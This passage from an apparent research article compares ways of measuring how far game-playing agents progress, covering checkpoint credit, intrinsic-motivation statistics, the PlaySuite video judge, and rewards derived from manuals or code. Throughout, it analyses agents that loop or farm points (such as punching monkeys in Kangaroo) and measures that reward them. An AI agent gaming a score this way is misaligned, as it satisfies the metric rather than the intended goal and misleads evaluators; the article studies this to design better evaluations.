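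In the Doom II walkthrough, the first level ends after about two minutes, although one of the researchers, who had never played the game, finished it in under 20 seconds. The video may include menus or a search for secrets. Either way, the share of the score assigned to that level reflects how one person happened to play. The walkthroughs also come from players who already know the games, so they leave out the time a newcomer would spend finding the way.

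An alternative is to give every checkpoint the same credit, as TextQuests does. One passage of the VideoGameBench paper also describes this rule, but the published checkpoint scores are based on timestamps in the video for nearly every game. Kirby's Dream Land has eight checkpoints and Pokémon Crystal has 21. With equal credit, the two leading models would have scored 1.25 per cent instead of 0.48, and GPT-4o 0.48 instead of 0.09. The order stays the same, but their lead over GPT-4o shrinks from about five to one to less than three to one. Equal credit isn't neutral either, because adding checkpoints to an easy section makes that section worth more.

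Both rules work poorly for games without an ending, because the video's length depends on how good the recorded player was. In Kangaroo, the first rescue is worth about a third of the total if the video stops after three rescues, but about 3 per cent if the player survives for 30.

### Habits that look like goals

A recording contains everything the player did, including actions unrelated to winning. Murphy had to press Start twice to begin Bubble Bobble, so Start became a move that playfun could reuse. When the monsters closed in, the program used Start to pause the game for about a thousand frames, until it found a promising way to continue.

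That habit affected only the choice of moves, but a player's habits can also affect the measure of progress. Someone who punches every monkey in Kangaroo before climbing produces a recording in which the score rises throughout and the mother's height changes only occasionally. Learnfun would then give a high weight to orderings that include the score. Recordings from several players would help if some players went straight for the baby, because the height would rise early in their recordings while the score stayed low.

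More recordings of good play would not remove the frame counter, however, because it rises for every player. A recording in which nobody touches the controls might let a researcher rule it out. In the worked example, the world and level would stay at 1 and 3 while the counter rose as usual, so a researcher could discard the counter and keep only (world, level). The agent that stands still would then get 0 and the one that reaches level 2-1 would get 0.50, which is the right order.

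The same method could in principle handle points scored without making progress, if someone supplied a recording of a player punching monkeys for five minutes and labeled it as no progress. But that person would first have to know that the goal of Kangaroo is to rescue the baby.

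## One rule for every game

Counting levels, decoding memory and recording a good player all require separate preparation for each game. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this work. Some calculate statistics of an agent's experience, such as how varied its screens were, which requires no information about the game's aim. Others show an AI model a video of the run and have it answer the same questions for every game.

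### Three statistics of an agent's experience

The statistics come from research on intrinsic motivation, in which agents learn from rewards that don't depend on a particular task, such as the bonus for unfamiliar screens in random network distillation. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) calculated three of these statistics from the recorded experience of several agents. They mainly wanted a quick way to compare such rewards without training a new agent for each one, but they also suggested that researchers could use the statistics to grade agents when no task reward or human recording is available.

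To simplify the screens, a program first turned each frame grey, shrank it to 8 by 8 pixels and sorted each pixel's brightness into four classes, much as Go-Explore does when it forms its cells. Frames that look the same afterwards count as one screen. The program then counted how often each screen *i*, followed by action *j*, led to each screen *k*. All three statistics are calculated from these counts.

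Input entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over many different screens. If *p*ᵢ is the share of time it spends on screen *i*, then

*C* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

An agent that loops through four screens and spends equal time on each gets ln 4, or about 1.4. One that passes through 100 screens at an even pace gets ln 100, or about 4.6.

Information gain measures how much the agent's experience reduces uncertainty about which screen follows each action:

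*I* = Σᵢⱼ (*H*[Dir(1)] − *H*[Dir(1 + *n*ᵢⱼ)])

Here *H* is entropy and Dir is a Dirichlet distribution, which represents a belief about the probabilities of the possible next screens. At the start, this belief is the same for every screen. The list *n*ᵢⱼ contains a 1 for each next screen the agent has seen after taking action *j* on screen *i*, and a 0 for the rest. Seeing the same transition again doesn't change the list, so a loop that repeats exactly adds no information after its first round.

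Empowerment measures the agent's influence over what it sees next:

*E* = *H*(*a* | *x*) − *H*(*a* | *x*, *x*′)

The first term is the uncertainty about the action *a* given only the current screen *x*, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the next screen *x*′ as well. Suppose an agent moves left or right equally often. If the two moves lead to different screens, the next screen reveals the action and *E* is ln 2, or about 0.69. If walls block both moves, the screen stays the same and *E* is zero.

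### Comparison with points and with human play

Matusch and his co-authors used three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a Minecraft task in which the player chops wood. In each Atari game they recorded seven agents for 100 million frames. One agent did nothing and another pressed buttons at random. A third learned from points with PPO, a standard training method. The other four used a curiosity bonus, either random network distillation (RND) or a related method called ICM, each with and without points. Minecraft runs more slowly, so they recorded five agents there for 12 million frames each. This gave 26 pairs of agent and environment.

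They compared the statistics with the reward from the game and with human similarity, which is the overlap between the screens that an agent visited and those that human players visited:

*S* = (screens that both visited) / (screens that at least one of them visited)

Human similarity needs a recording of human play for each game, so it isn't a general measure. It served as a reference for the three statistics, which need no recording. The Atari recordings contain about 250,000 frames per game.

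The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 means no linear relation.

| Environment | Entropy and reward | Information gain and reward | Empowerment and reward | Entropy and human similarity | Information gain and human similarity | Empowerment and human similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
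| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All 26 pairs | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Across all 26 pairs, entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with human similarity than reward did (0.67). Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend such statistics over task rewards when the goal is an agent that behaves like a human player.

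The correlations vary widely between games, which the pooled figures don't show. Entropy almost duplicates the reward in Minecraft, while in Montezuma's Revenge none of the three statistics correlates much with it. A low correlation with points isn't necessarily a fault in a progress measure. But each Atari row is based on only seven agents, and Matusch and colleagues warn that the figures for single environments are not statistically significant.

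### The agents behind the correlations

One of the seven agents did nothing, and it came last on all three statistics in every environment. This is an advantage over the score, because an inactive agent can outscore agents that try to play Tennis. However, including the inactive agent inflates the correlations, because it is far below the others on both quantities. Recalculated without it from the values in the paper's appendix, the correlation between entropy and human similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.80 in Breakout, from 0.89 to 0.62 in Seaquest and from 0.83 to 0.05 in Montezuma's Revenge. Six agents are too few for a firm conclusion, but the strong correlation in Montezuma's Revenge came almost entirely from the difference between the inactive agent and the rest.

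The individual values for that game show why.

| Agent in Montezuma's Revenge | Reward per step | Input entropy | Empowerment | Human similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.0000 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.0001 |
| Random | 0.0003 | 7.18 | 0.13 | 0.0069 |
| PPO | 0.0003 | 7.18 | 0.14 | 0.0070 |
| ICM without points | 0.0000 | 7.91 | 0.26 | 0.0063 |
| RND without points | 0.2163 | 8.44 | 0.17 | 0.0081 |
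| ICM with points | 1.0620 | 7.11 | 0.19 | 0.0075 |
| RND with points | 4.2374 | 7.49 | 0.14 | 0.0120 |

ICM without points earned almost no reward. Opening a door out of the first room earns points, so this agent must almost never have left that room. Yet it had the highest empowerment of all the agents. Its entropy was also higher than that of RND with points, which earned far more reward than any other agent. Evidently, varied play in one room can produce more entropy than travelling far, especially if the agent keeps taking the same route.

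Entropy also rises when things happen that the agent did not cause. In Seaquest, the inactive agent has an entropy of 6.7, equivalent to seeing about 800 different screens equally often, because fish and submarines cross the screen whatever the player does. In Minecraft, the random agent has the highest entropy, which Matusch and colleagues suspect comes from swinging the camera around. A looping Kangaroo agent would also get some credit, because new monkeys would keep arriving.

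Empowerment has a different weakness. In Breakout, the random agent has the highest empowerment because it uses every action and nearly all of them move the paddle. An expert that always chose the same action on a given screen would have zero empowerment, because its action would be known before the next screen appeared.

Human similarity ranked the best agent first in Montezuma's Revenge, but it can penalise progress. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 different screens. An agent that visits all of them and 9,000 others gets 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, while an agent that visits only half of them and nothing else gets 500/1,000, or 0.5. In Seaquest, PPO earned nearly five times as much reward as random play, but its human similarity was only half that of random play.

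The definitions also leave room for choice. Matusch and colleagues counted only the first occurrence of each transition in the information gain, which was sensible because the games are nearly deterministic. When they counted every repetition, the correlation with human similarity changed from 0.79 to −0.36, so agents that played less like people tended to get somewhat higher values. A researcher who had only the information gain values would not have noticed this.

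### Later tests in other environments

The closest later test used Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 26 children and 24 adults play for up to 20 minutes. The participants learned what the buttons did but received no goal and saw no score. Crafter has achievements, such as building a tool, and some depend on earlier ones, so the share a player unlocks tracks progress more closely than a point total does.

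Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not related to achievements, perhaps because a player can raise it by trying every button everywhere, even though most attempts have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety matters more early in exploration and control more later.

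The result supports two of the statistics, but it depends on how Lidayan and colleagues chose to describe the game. To calculate information gain and empowerment, they described each state by the object in front of the player, the inventory and any recent gain in health or supplies, rather than by a shrunken image. They left out ordinary movement. These choices suit Crafter, where most achievements involve collecting or making something, but leaving out movement in Montezuma's Revenge would remove most of the journey. The researchers acknowledge that their calculations are sensitive to how they represent states.

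The statistics also didn't reflect a difference between two of the trained agents. The agent with a handmade reward for achievements did better on most of the exploration scores than the agent with a curiosity reward, but the two had similar entropy and empowerment.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) extended empowerment to agents that read and write text. This version measures how much an action influences states several steps ahead, not only the next one. A neural network estimates empowerment from many recorded runs, without access to goals or rewards. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where one can calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations with them between 0.80 and 0.94.

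Looping agents have low empowerment. An agent walled into two squares has very little, while one that can push the surrounding boxes aside has much more. Higher empowerment was associated with better average performance across text games, websites and tool-use tasks. The mathematical argument for this link assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, so an agent that can reach many states will do well on average. But an Atari game has only one or a few aims, and an agent may be able to reach most of the fortress without ever going to the treasure. Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a complement to measures of task success.

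### PlaySuite: the same questions about 5,734 games

A model that takes screen images as input can recognise events that these statistics can't distinguish, such as a victory message or a new level. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to grade play in PlaySuite, a benchmark that appeared in October 2026. Writing a separate measure for each game would be impractical because PlaySuite contains 5,734 games by independent developers, 5,630 from the website itch.io and 104 from PyWeek, a competition for games written in Python.

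The judge is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model that accepts video. It receives one frame per second of a run that usually lasts about five minutes. The prompt instructs it not to rate skill or overall progress, but only to report whether certain events are visible at least once:

- The game responds to the player's input at least twice.
- A score, resource count or similar indicator increases.
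- The player enters an area or level that did not appear earlier.
- A message or marker shows that the player has completed a checkpoint or objective.
- A victory screen or the closing credits appear.

The judge also counts the player's deaths and different interactions, notes whether most of the video shows the same thing repeating, and gives a time for each event. A fixed rule then converts the answers into one of five levels. The program checks the conditions in this table from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies.

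| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Completed (4) | Victory screen or closing credits |
| Substantial (3) | Completed checkpoint or objective, or both a new area and an increased score |
| Partial (2) | New area or increased score |
| Minimal (1) | Visible control and at least two different interactions |
| None (0) | None of the above |

Because the observations are separate from the rating, a reader who doubts a rating can go to the stated moment in the video and check it. In *FlashAdventure*, by contrast, the judge works through a different list of milestones for each game.

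PlaySuite still uses some information about each game. The judge receives the title, genre and description, along with the controls or the developer's instructions. The developers had already published these texts, so Varghese and colleagues didn't have to write them. An Atari version could use the manuals the same way, so it would need only a little new knowledge about each game.

Judging also takes little compute. One H100 processor can grade about 277 full-length videos in an hour, so grading ten five-minute episodes of each of 60 Atari games would take a little over two hours.

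The number of games matters when models are close in ability. Varghese and colleagues tested 14 open models and compared the full ranking on itch.io with rankings from random samples of games. With 50 games, about as many as researchers commonly use on the Atari, the median rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.85, but the same model came first in only 49 per cent of samples. With 2,000 games, that rose to 87.5 per cent.

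Most runs made little progress. Gemma-4-26B, when given a short history of its previous actions, had the best average on itch.io at 1.02, just above "minimal". Varghese and colleagues note that these averages aren't percentages of the game completed. They tested only open models, so the results don't show what the leading closed models can do.

### How closely the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, six people independently rated 60 videos, 45 from itch.io and 15 from PyWeek, without knowing which model had played. Varghese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. It is 1 when all raters agree and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.624 among the six people and 0.605 with the judge as a seventh rater.

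The small drop slightly understates how much the judge disagrees with people, because only six of the 21 pairs formed by the seven raters include the judge. The other 15 pairs are between people, which keeps the overall figure higher. If the overall spread of ratings stayed about the same, the agreement between the judge and a typical person would be roughly 0.56, slightly lower than the agreement between people. People often disagreed about how far a run had got, even on a five-level scale.

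The other comparison is a lenient test. On a five-level scale, the judge's rating was within one level of a person's in 90.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 93.0 per cent between two people. Two raters who picked levels at random would be within one level of each other 52 per cent of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible combinations qualify. A judge that always answered "minimal" would be within one level of every "none", "minimal" and "partial" rating. In the main results on itch.io without a history, at least 80 per cent of every model's runs were rated "none" or "minimal". If the human ratings of the validation videos had a similar distribution, that judge would be within one level of them more than 80 per cent of the time.

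The test also does not penalize a judge for confusing "minimal" with "partial", because the two are only one level apart. PlaySuite relies on that distinction, since it reports the share of runs that reach at least "partial".

Results depend on the choice of judge. A larger Qwen model's ratings were within one level of people's in 91.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 77.3 per cent for Gemma-4-31B. Yet Gemma's answers to the individual yes-or-no questions matched people's 82.5 per cent of the time, close to the default judge's 84.4 per cent, so some mistakes must affect the rating much more than others. For example, if a judge mistakes another screen for a victory screen, a "minimal" run is rated "completed".

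In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that simple agreement can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the others. They also describe a test on 100 games built by AI agents, in which people had labelled whether certain behaviours worked. A video judge reached a balanced accuracy of 78.41 per cent, while programs that checked the running game reached 92.59 per cent. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both outcomes, so a judge that always approved would get 50 per cent. The task was to verify game mechanics, not to measure progress, but the result supports Ouyang and colleagues' decision to read game state directly in GameWorld to avoid errors by a model judge.

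### A looping agent under the PlaySuite rule

It is unclear whether anyone has graded Atari runs with a judge of this kind. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 20 Atari games in November 2026 and still ranked the models by points. It used a model as a judge only to identify the causes of failures. It also avoided most of the problem by choosing games that give clear feedback within 30 seconds. Its selection includes only one of the seven games with a reported case of looping, Q*bert.

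We can still apply PlaySuite's written rule to hypothetical Atari runs, assuming the judge detects every event correctly. The last column shows the result if points did not count.

| Run | Visible events | Published rule | Rule without points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: punches monkeys on the bottom floor until time runs out | Points | Partial | Minimal |
| Kangaroo: climbs to the last ladder without earning points | Controlled movement | Minimal | Minimal |
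| Kangaroo: rescues the baby and starts the next level | Points, new level | Substantial | Partial |
| Pitfall!: runs through ten screens without finding treasure | New areas | Partial | Partial |
| Montezuma's Revenge: opens one door and dies in the next room | Points, new area | Substantial | Partial |
| Montezuma's Revenge: reaches the treasure and starts the next level | Points, new areas | Substantial | Partial |
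| Breakout: hits one brick | Points | Partial | Minimal |
| Breakout: clears most of the first wall | Points | Partial | Minimal |

Unlike the score, the published rule ranks the Kangaroo agent that rescues the baby above the one that fights monkeys. It also gives a thousand punches the same level as one. But the looping agent still gets "partial" for a rise in points alone. This is the same level as the agent that crosses ten screens in Pitfall! gets, and a higher level than that of the agent that nearly reaches the baby without scoring.

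The judge reports whether a run is stuck or looping, but the rule doesn't use that answer. Using it might not help, because the prompt defines looping as the same action or scene repeating with no visible change for most of the video, and in Kangaroo the monkeys keep moving and the score keeps rising. A broader definition could flag this agent, but it might also flag a good Pong player, who does much the same thing all match.

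The question about points covers any visible numeric score, and the prompt doesn't specify whose. A Pong player who loses 21–0 could therefore reach "partial" through the opponent's points.

Using points may have affected PlaySuite's results. Without a history, runs in simulation games reached at least "partial" 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent in adventure games. Simulation games often display money or other resources, which can rise after a few clicks. Some of the difference may therefore come from the rule rather than the difficulty of the games.

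One frame per second should be enough to notice a new room or a higher score, because both stay on the screen. But that rate is often too slow to show how the player earned the points. Fu and colleagues give an example from Assault, where an enemy shot appears and hits the player within about 0.2 seconds.

### What a stricter rule would cost

Removing points from the rule would lower the looping Kangaroo agent to "minimal", but it would also lower a Breakout player who clears most of the wall. Breakout has one screen, so apart from the start of the second wall, the judge would have almost nothing left to report. Weak and strong runs would often get the same level in Asteroids or Boxing too, even though the score works well in all three games.

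A milder change would rank reaching new areas above scoring points on a six-level scale. The looping agent would then rank below the Pitfall! runner, and the scale would work no worse for Breakout. But the agent that fights monkeys would still rank above the one that climbs almost to the baby, because the climb takes place on one screen and triggers none of the questions about progress.

Another option would be to count points only in games where they are the aim. Someone would have to sort the games, although a language model might be able to do it from the manuals. Varghese and colleagues used one to assign the PyWeek games to nine genres from their descriptions and instructions. But genre alone would not be enough. They give both Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders as examples of action games, so Kangaroo and Breakout would probably both fall into that genre too.

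## Whether a measure can be general without being told the goal

PlaySuite's rule could treat points differently, but part of the problem may affect every general measure, because a rule that is the same for every game has no information about what the player is trying to do in a particular game.

### Two goals for the same game

Some people play Super Mario Bros. for the highest possible score, while speedrunners try to finish as fast as they can and use warp zones to skip whole worlds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two runs are played on the same cartridge under the same rules. Run A finishes the game in six minutes with 80,000 points, and run B goes through every level and finishes in 40 minutes with 500,000. A speedrunner ranks A first, but a player who wants points ranks B first.

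Any measure that receives only the play (the screen images, the button presses and the contents of memory) assigns the two runs numbers *M*(A) and *M*(B). If *M*(A) is larger, the measure is wrong for the player who wants points. If *M*(B) is larger, it is wrong for the speedrunner, and if the two are equal, it is wrong for both. No such measure can therefore be right for every goal. Giving it the game's complete program would not help, because the program is the same whichever goal the player has, so the rules of a game don't determine its goal.

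Descriptions of Atari games likewise differ on the goal. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the official manual for Ms. Pac-Man, which states that the objective is to score as many points as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as eating all the dots in the maze while avoiding the ghosts. The same player usually does better under both descriptions, but an agent that lures ghosts and eats them could outscore one that clears more of the maze.

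The argument is valid, but it matters only when two goals that people actually have rank the same runs differently. In Breakout, a player who keeps missing the ball does badly whether the goal is speed or points. A measure could be wrong for many goals that nobody has, such as losing at Pong, and still be useful.

### What published games have in common

Designers want players to understand what to do, so published games tend to follow conventions. Level numbers usually go up, a message or special screen usually follows a victory, and commercial games used to come with a manual that explained the aim. A measure that relies on such conventions can be right for most games without separate information about each one.

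People and recent models have finished ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions, which shows that players can often work out a goal for themselves. But the benchmark's developers kept only games that enough testers could finish. Varghese and colleagues also selected their games, requiring at least five ratings on the website and an average above 3 out of 5, partly to ensure that the games had coherent goals. A rule based on conventions may therefore work better on these benchmarks than on games not selected this way.

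Some older games don't follow the conventions. In *Octax*, Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) adapted 21 games for CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s, so that agents could train on them. To find the score in memory, they watched how values changed while people played, taking rising values as likely scores and falling values as likely lives or health. In Squash, however, the reward they chose is the number of lives left, which falls during play. In the bombing game Airplane, the reward goes down when the level counter goes up, and the game ends when that counter reaches 6. A rule that treated a higher level number as progress would therefore often rank runs of Airplane in the opposite order from this reward.

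In two other games, Radji and colleagues changed the program itself. They modified Cavern so that a counter rises whenever the player gets further left than before. In Space Flight, they added a counter that rises with every frame the ship survives. Whether a frame counter measures progress depends on what the player is supposed to do. The same kind of counter gave learnfun a false measure of progress, but in Space Flight it is a reasonable measure of distance because the ship is crossing an asteroid field.

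### Where knowledge of the goal comes from

The statement that a new level is progress is knowledge about goals, since it describes what players usually want. But a researcher can write it once for all games, so a measure of progress can work without per-game knowledge. It still needs some assumption about goals. Even someone who grades a run by input entropy assumes that seeing more is better.

When the general assumption is wrong or too vague, the measure needs information about the particular game. A person can write that information down, for example as a list of weighted memory addresses. Other researchers can read the list and object to it, but the work grows with the number of games.

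A recording of play also contains information about the goal, because a speedrunner and a player who collects points produce different recordings. But one recording can fit several goals, for example if the player punches a few monkeys on the way to the baby kangaroo.

A measure that uses a pretrained model as the judge can look more general than it is, because the model's training data supplies information about games that the evaluator would otherwise have to prepare. That data probably includes descriptions of Kangaroo and Montezuma's Revenge but may include nothing about an obscure game, and the evaluator can't easily find out which facts affected a rating. If a model judges famous Atari games well, it may be relying on memorized descriptions of their aims. Varghese and colleagues chose games by independent developers partly so that models could not succeed by using memorized walkthroughs,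 and this choice also makes it harder for the judge to rely on memorized information. In their survey, Luo and colleagues find that broad pretraining lets models work with more kinds of games but does not remove the need for structure specific to each game.

Changing the game could show what a judge relies on. If its ratings get worse when the names, characters and colours change but the rules don't, it was probably using its memory of the original. If its ratings get worse when the victory message or the level number disappears, it was using game conventions.

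### Rewards from manuals

Manuals contain knowledge about one game at a time, but their authors wrote them decades ago for ordinary players, so researchers don't have to write anything new. Wu and colleagues tried to turn such manuals into rewards for Atari agents. Their method, Read and Reward, works as follows:

1. A language model answers general questions from the manual, such as what the objective of the game is.
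2. A program picks the ten most important objects mentioned in the text, and the model looks up what happens when the player hits each of them.
3. A second language model receives these answers and decides whether a player who wants to win should hit the object.
4. During play, the agent gets 5 points of extra reward for touching an object if the answer was yes, and loses 5 if it was no.

The questions are the same for every game. Wu and colleagues tested the method on Skiing, Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. In the last three, they withheld the score until the end of the episode, which makes learning much harder. With the extra reward, a standard agent improved from −23 to −5 in Tennis and from 452 to 580 in Ms. Pac-Man. When the agent received points as usual, the manual sped up training but did not raise the final score. (A second table, with averages over three runs, gives one of the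 Breakout agents −4.5 points. The score in that game can't be negative, so the Breakout results need some caution.)

The method worked equally well with the official manuals, which are two or three pages long, and with much shorter descriptions from Wikipedia. Finding the objects on the screen was harder than reading the text. A program found the objects without human labels only in Skiing, where it sometimes confused the skier with a tree. For the other three games, people marked the names and positions of objects in about 15 frames, and a simple model learned to calculate the positions from RAM.

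A yes or no for each object is also a crude description of a game. In Ms. Pac-Man, touching a ghost is usually fatal, but after eating an energy pill the player can eat the ghosts for points. Whether the player should touch a ghost therefore changes during play, but the reward stays the same.

A year later, *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write a complete reward function in code. The model received a short description of the game and a list of the object types on the screen, but not the score. It first wrote small functions for relations between objects, such as a collision, and then combined them into a reward between −1 and 1. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one of the resulting reward functions gives 1 for reaching the top and −1 for hitting a car, plus a small amount for progress towards the top.

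A reader can check this code line by line, which is an advantage over a judge that only returns a rating. But if a function gives 0.1 for height at every step, an agent that waits just below the top will soon collect more than the single reward for crossing. To measure how far a run got, an evaluator would have to use the greatest height reached or reward only new height.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained agents with the generated rewards in Pong, Freeway, Skiing and Seaquest for 10 million frames, with three runs each. In Freeway and Seaquest, these agents scored about as well as agents trained on the real score. In Pong, they improved but still scored lower than agents trained on the real score. When the researchers skipped the step about relations, the model wrote a Freeway reward function that failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agents didn't learn.

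They also edited the game descriptions to add missing information, and took the positions of the objects from OCAtari, whose programmers had already decoded each game's memory. They judged success by the game's score, which is reasonable in Pong. But in Kangaroo, a generated reward that correctly favoured the joey over the monkeys could look like a failure by the same test.

*TextAtari* (2025) uses game manuals to help an agent play, not to measure its progress. The agent receives a summary of each manual, written by a language model in at most 300 tokens (word fragments), that covers the controls, the scoring and how the game ends.

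### Rewards from source code

A game's program may contain information that the manual leaves out, such as where the score is stored in memory. Radji and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the machine instructions of their 21 games, without names or comments, and asked it for one function that returned the score and another that detected the end of the game. They compared these functions with their own code.

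The score function matched in 12 games, but the end-of-game function matched in only four. Many games can end in more than one way, and the model tended to find one condition or none. In Pong, it found the right place in memory but didn't account for the value combining both players' scores. Radji and colleagues conclude that people still need to check such functions. They also warn that a different answer isn't always wrong, because another variable might work equally well. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, so current models would probably do better.

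The model got both functions right in four games, including Cavern. But the correct score in Cavern was the counter of leftward progress that the researchers had added, so the model only had to find a measure people had already chosen.

In November 2026, Qiu, Xu and colleagues used source code on a much larger scale in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*. They wanted browser games for training an agent and started with 2,522. A coding agent read each game's program and reported the objective, the controls, how the game starts and ends, and which variable holds the score.

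It found no score in 923 games, or 37 per cent. The researchers then applied a strict filter that required, among other things, that the score rise with better play, change often, depend on the player and not grow merely with time. Only 395 games passed, or 16 per cent. These figures don't measure how many games had a clear goal, because the filter also removed games with missing files or unsuitable technology, and a puzzle can have an obvious solution without any score. Still, they suggest that a general rule based on points would leave out a large share of browser games. Even the 395 games shared no reliable signal that a game had ended, so Qiu and colleagues stopped each training episode after a fixed amount of play.

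Requiring that a score not grow with time alone would exclude frame counters but not the score in Kangaroo, which changes often, depends on the player and usually rises with better play. Reading the code can show that every punch adds points, but someone still has to decide whether punching is the goal.

| Work | What the model read | What the model produced | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
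| Wu and colleagues | Manuals | A yes or no for each object | General questions, and object labels in three of the four games |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Short descriptions and object types | Reward code | Corrected descriptions and a way to extract objects |
| Radji and colleagues | Machine instructions | Functions for the score and the end of the game | Correct answers for comparison, and added counters in two games |
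| Qiu and colleagues | Source code | The objective, the score variable and its properties | Conditions that a score had to meet |

### Three agents in Kangaroo

An invented example shows how the measures differ on the same runs. The puncher stays on the bottom floor and fights monkeys. The climber reaches the joey once and loses its last life soon afterwards. The wanderer walks around the lower half of the first level and picks up fruit. The point values are also invented, with a monkey worth 200 points, a piece of fruit 100 and a rescue 1,000.

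| | Puncher | Climber | Wanderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys punched | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Fruit collected | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Rescues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Points | 9,000 | 2,500 | 600 |
| Greatest height on the first level | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Different screens, after simplification | 60 | 200 | 400 |
| Screens shared with a human recording of 300 | 30 | 150 | 100 |

A person who thinks the goal is the rescue would rank the climber first. The wanderer would probably come second, because it got halfway up, even if only by accident.

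| Measure | Ranking | What it needs for Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Puncher, climber, wanderer | Code that reads the points |
| Human-normalised score | Puncher, climber, wanderer | The same code and two reference scores |
| Completed levels | Climber, then a tie | A way to detect a new level |
| Level and height, from memory | Climber, wanderer, puncher | Memory addresses and weights |
| Learnfun | Depends on the orderings it finds | A recording |
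| Checkpoint at each rescue | Climber, then a tie | A walkthrough and selected images |
| Human similarity | Climber, wanderer, puncher | A recording |
| Input entropy | Wanderer, climber, puncher | Nothing |
| PlaySuite's rule | Climber, then a tie | A published description |
| Read and Reward, if monkeys are good | Puncher, climber, wanderer | A manual and object positions |
| Read and Reward, if monkeys are bad | Wanderer, climber, puncher | A manual and object positions |

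The table assumes that programs recognise every object, image and event correctly and, for entropy, that each agent divides its time equally among the screens it sees. Human similarity is 0.43 for the climber, 0.17 for the wanderer and 0.09 for the puncher.

Neither version of Read and Reward ranks the climber first. If the model classes monkeys, fruit and the joey as things to hit, the puncher gets 45 × 5 = 225, the climber 55 and the wanderer 30. If it classes monkeys as bad, the puncher gets −225, the climber 5 because it hit five monkeys on the way, and the wanderer 30. In both cases, the joey counts no more than a piece of fruit. Wu and colleagues designed these rewards to speed up training, and a researcher who wanted to measure progress with them would need a way to give the final aim more weight.

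Input entropy is the only measure in the table that needs nothing specific to the game, but it ranks the wanderer first. PlaySuite's rule comes closest to a general measure that works here. It ranks the climber first but can't distinguish between the other two, which both earned points without reaching a new level.

Other numbers would change some of the rankings. If the puncher lost its last life after ten monkeys, it would have 2,000 points and the score would correctly rank the climber first. The game's documentation could also be read to mean that the aim is to collect points, in which case the score's original ranking would be right.

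### A test with unfamiliar games

An experiment could show how well the measures work outside an invented example. Researchers would first fix every measure and record how much preparation time they allow for each new game. They would then choose perhaps 40 games that nobody had used to develop the measures.

Some of the games could be lesser-known Atari games. Others could be variations on Atari games. Blüml and colleagues made more than 224 variations of over 33 games by changing values in memory, including a version of Kangaroo with no monkeys or coconuts. New games would be especially useful, because a pretrained model can't have been trained on text about them. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write simple copies of Atari games, as well as versions with different rules, that people can play and agents can train on. A few of the new games should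 deliberately break the usual conventions, for instance with a level number that goes down.

For each game, the researchers would collect six runs, including one by an agent that does nothing, one by a looping agent if they can find or train one, and several by people and agents of different ability. Human raters would first read the instructions and play the game. Blüml and colleagues gave the 128 people in their study 10 to 15 minutes to practise, which would probably be enough here too. The raters would then rank the runs without knowing who or what had played them. Half the raters would see videos with the score covered, in case it influences their judgement.

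Six runs form 15 pairs, so 40 games give 600 pairs. For every pair with a clear majority among the raters, one can check whether a measure puts the same run first. The agreement in one game is then

agreement = (pairs in the same order + half of the ties) / all pairs with a clear majority

Random guessing would give an agreement of about 0.5. In the Kangaroo example, the score is right on one of three pairs, so its agreement is 0.33. The agreement is 0.67 for input entropy, 0.83 for completed levels, and 1 for level and height from memory. The researchers should calculate the agreement for each game before averaging, so that good results in Pong can't hide a failure in Kangaroo. If the agreement varied between games with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 40 games would have a standard error of about 0.04, small enough to detect large differences between measures.

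Even a good measure would not reach 1, because people also disagree with each other, as the PlaySuite ratings showed. The fair comparison is therefore the agreement between one rater and the majority of the others. A measure that came close to this level on unfamiliar games, without preparation for any of them, would be usefully general.

The same experiment could test how much the undetermined goal matters. A second group of raters would rank the runs by another goal that people really have for the game, such as points instead of the rescue. If the two groups disagree about a share *d* of the pairs, a measure that receives only the play can be right for just one group in each of those pairs. Its average agreement with the two groups can't exceed

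1 − *d*/2

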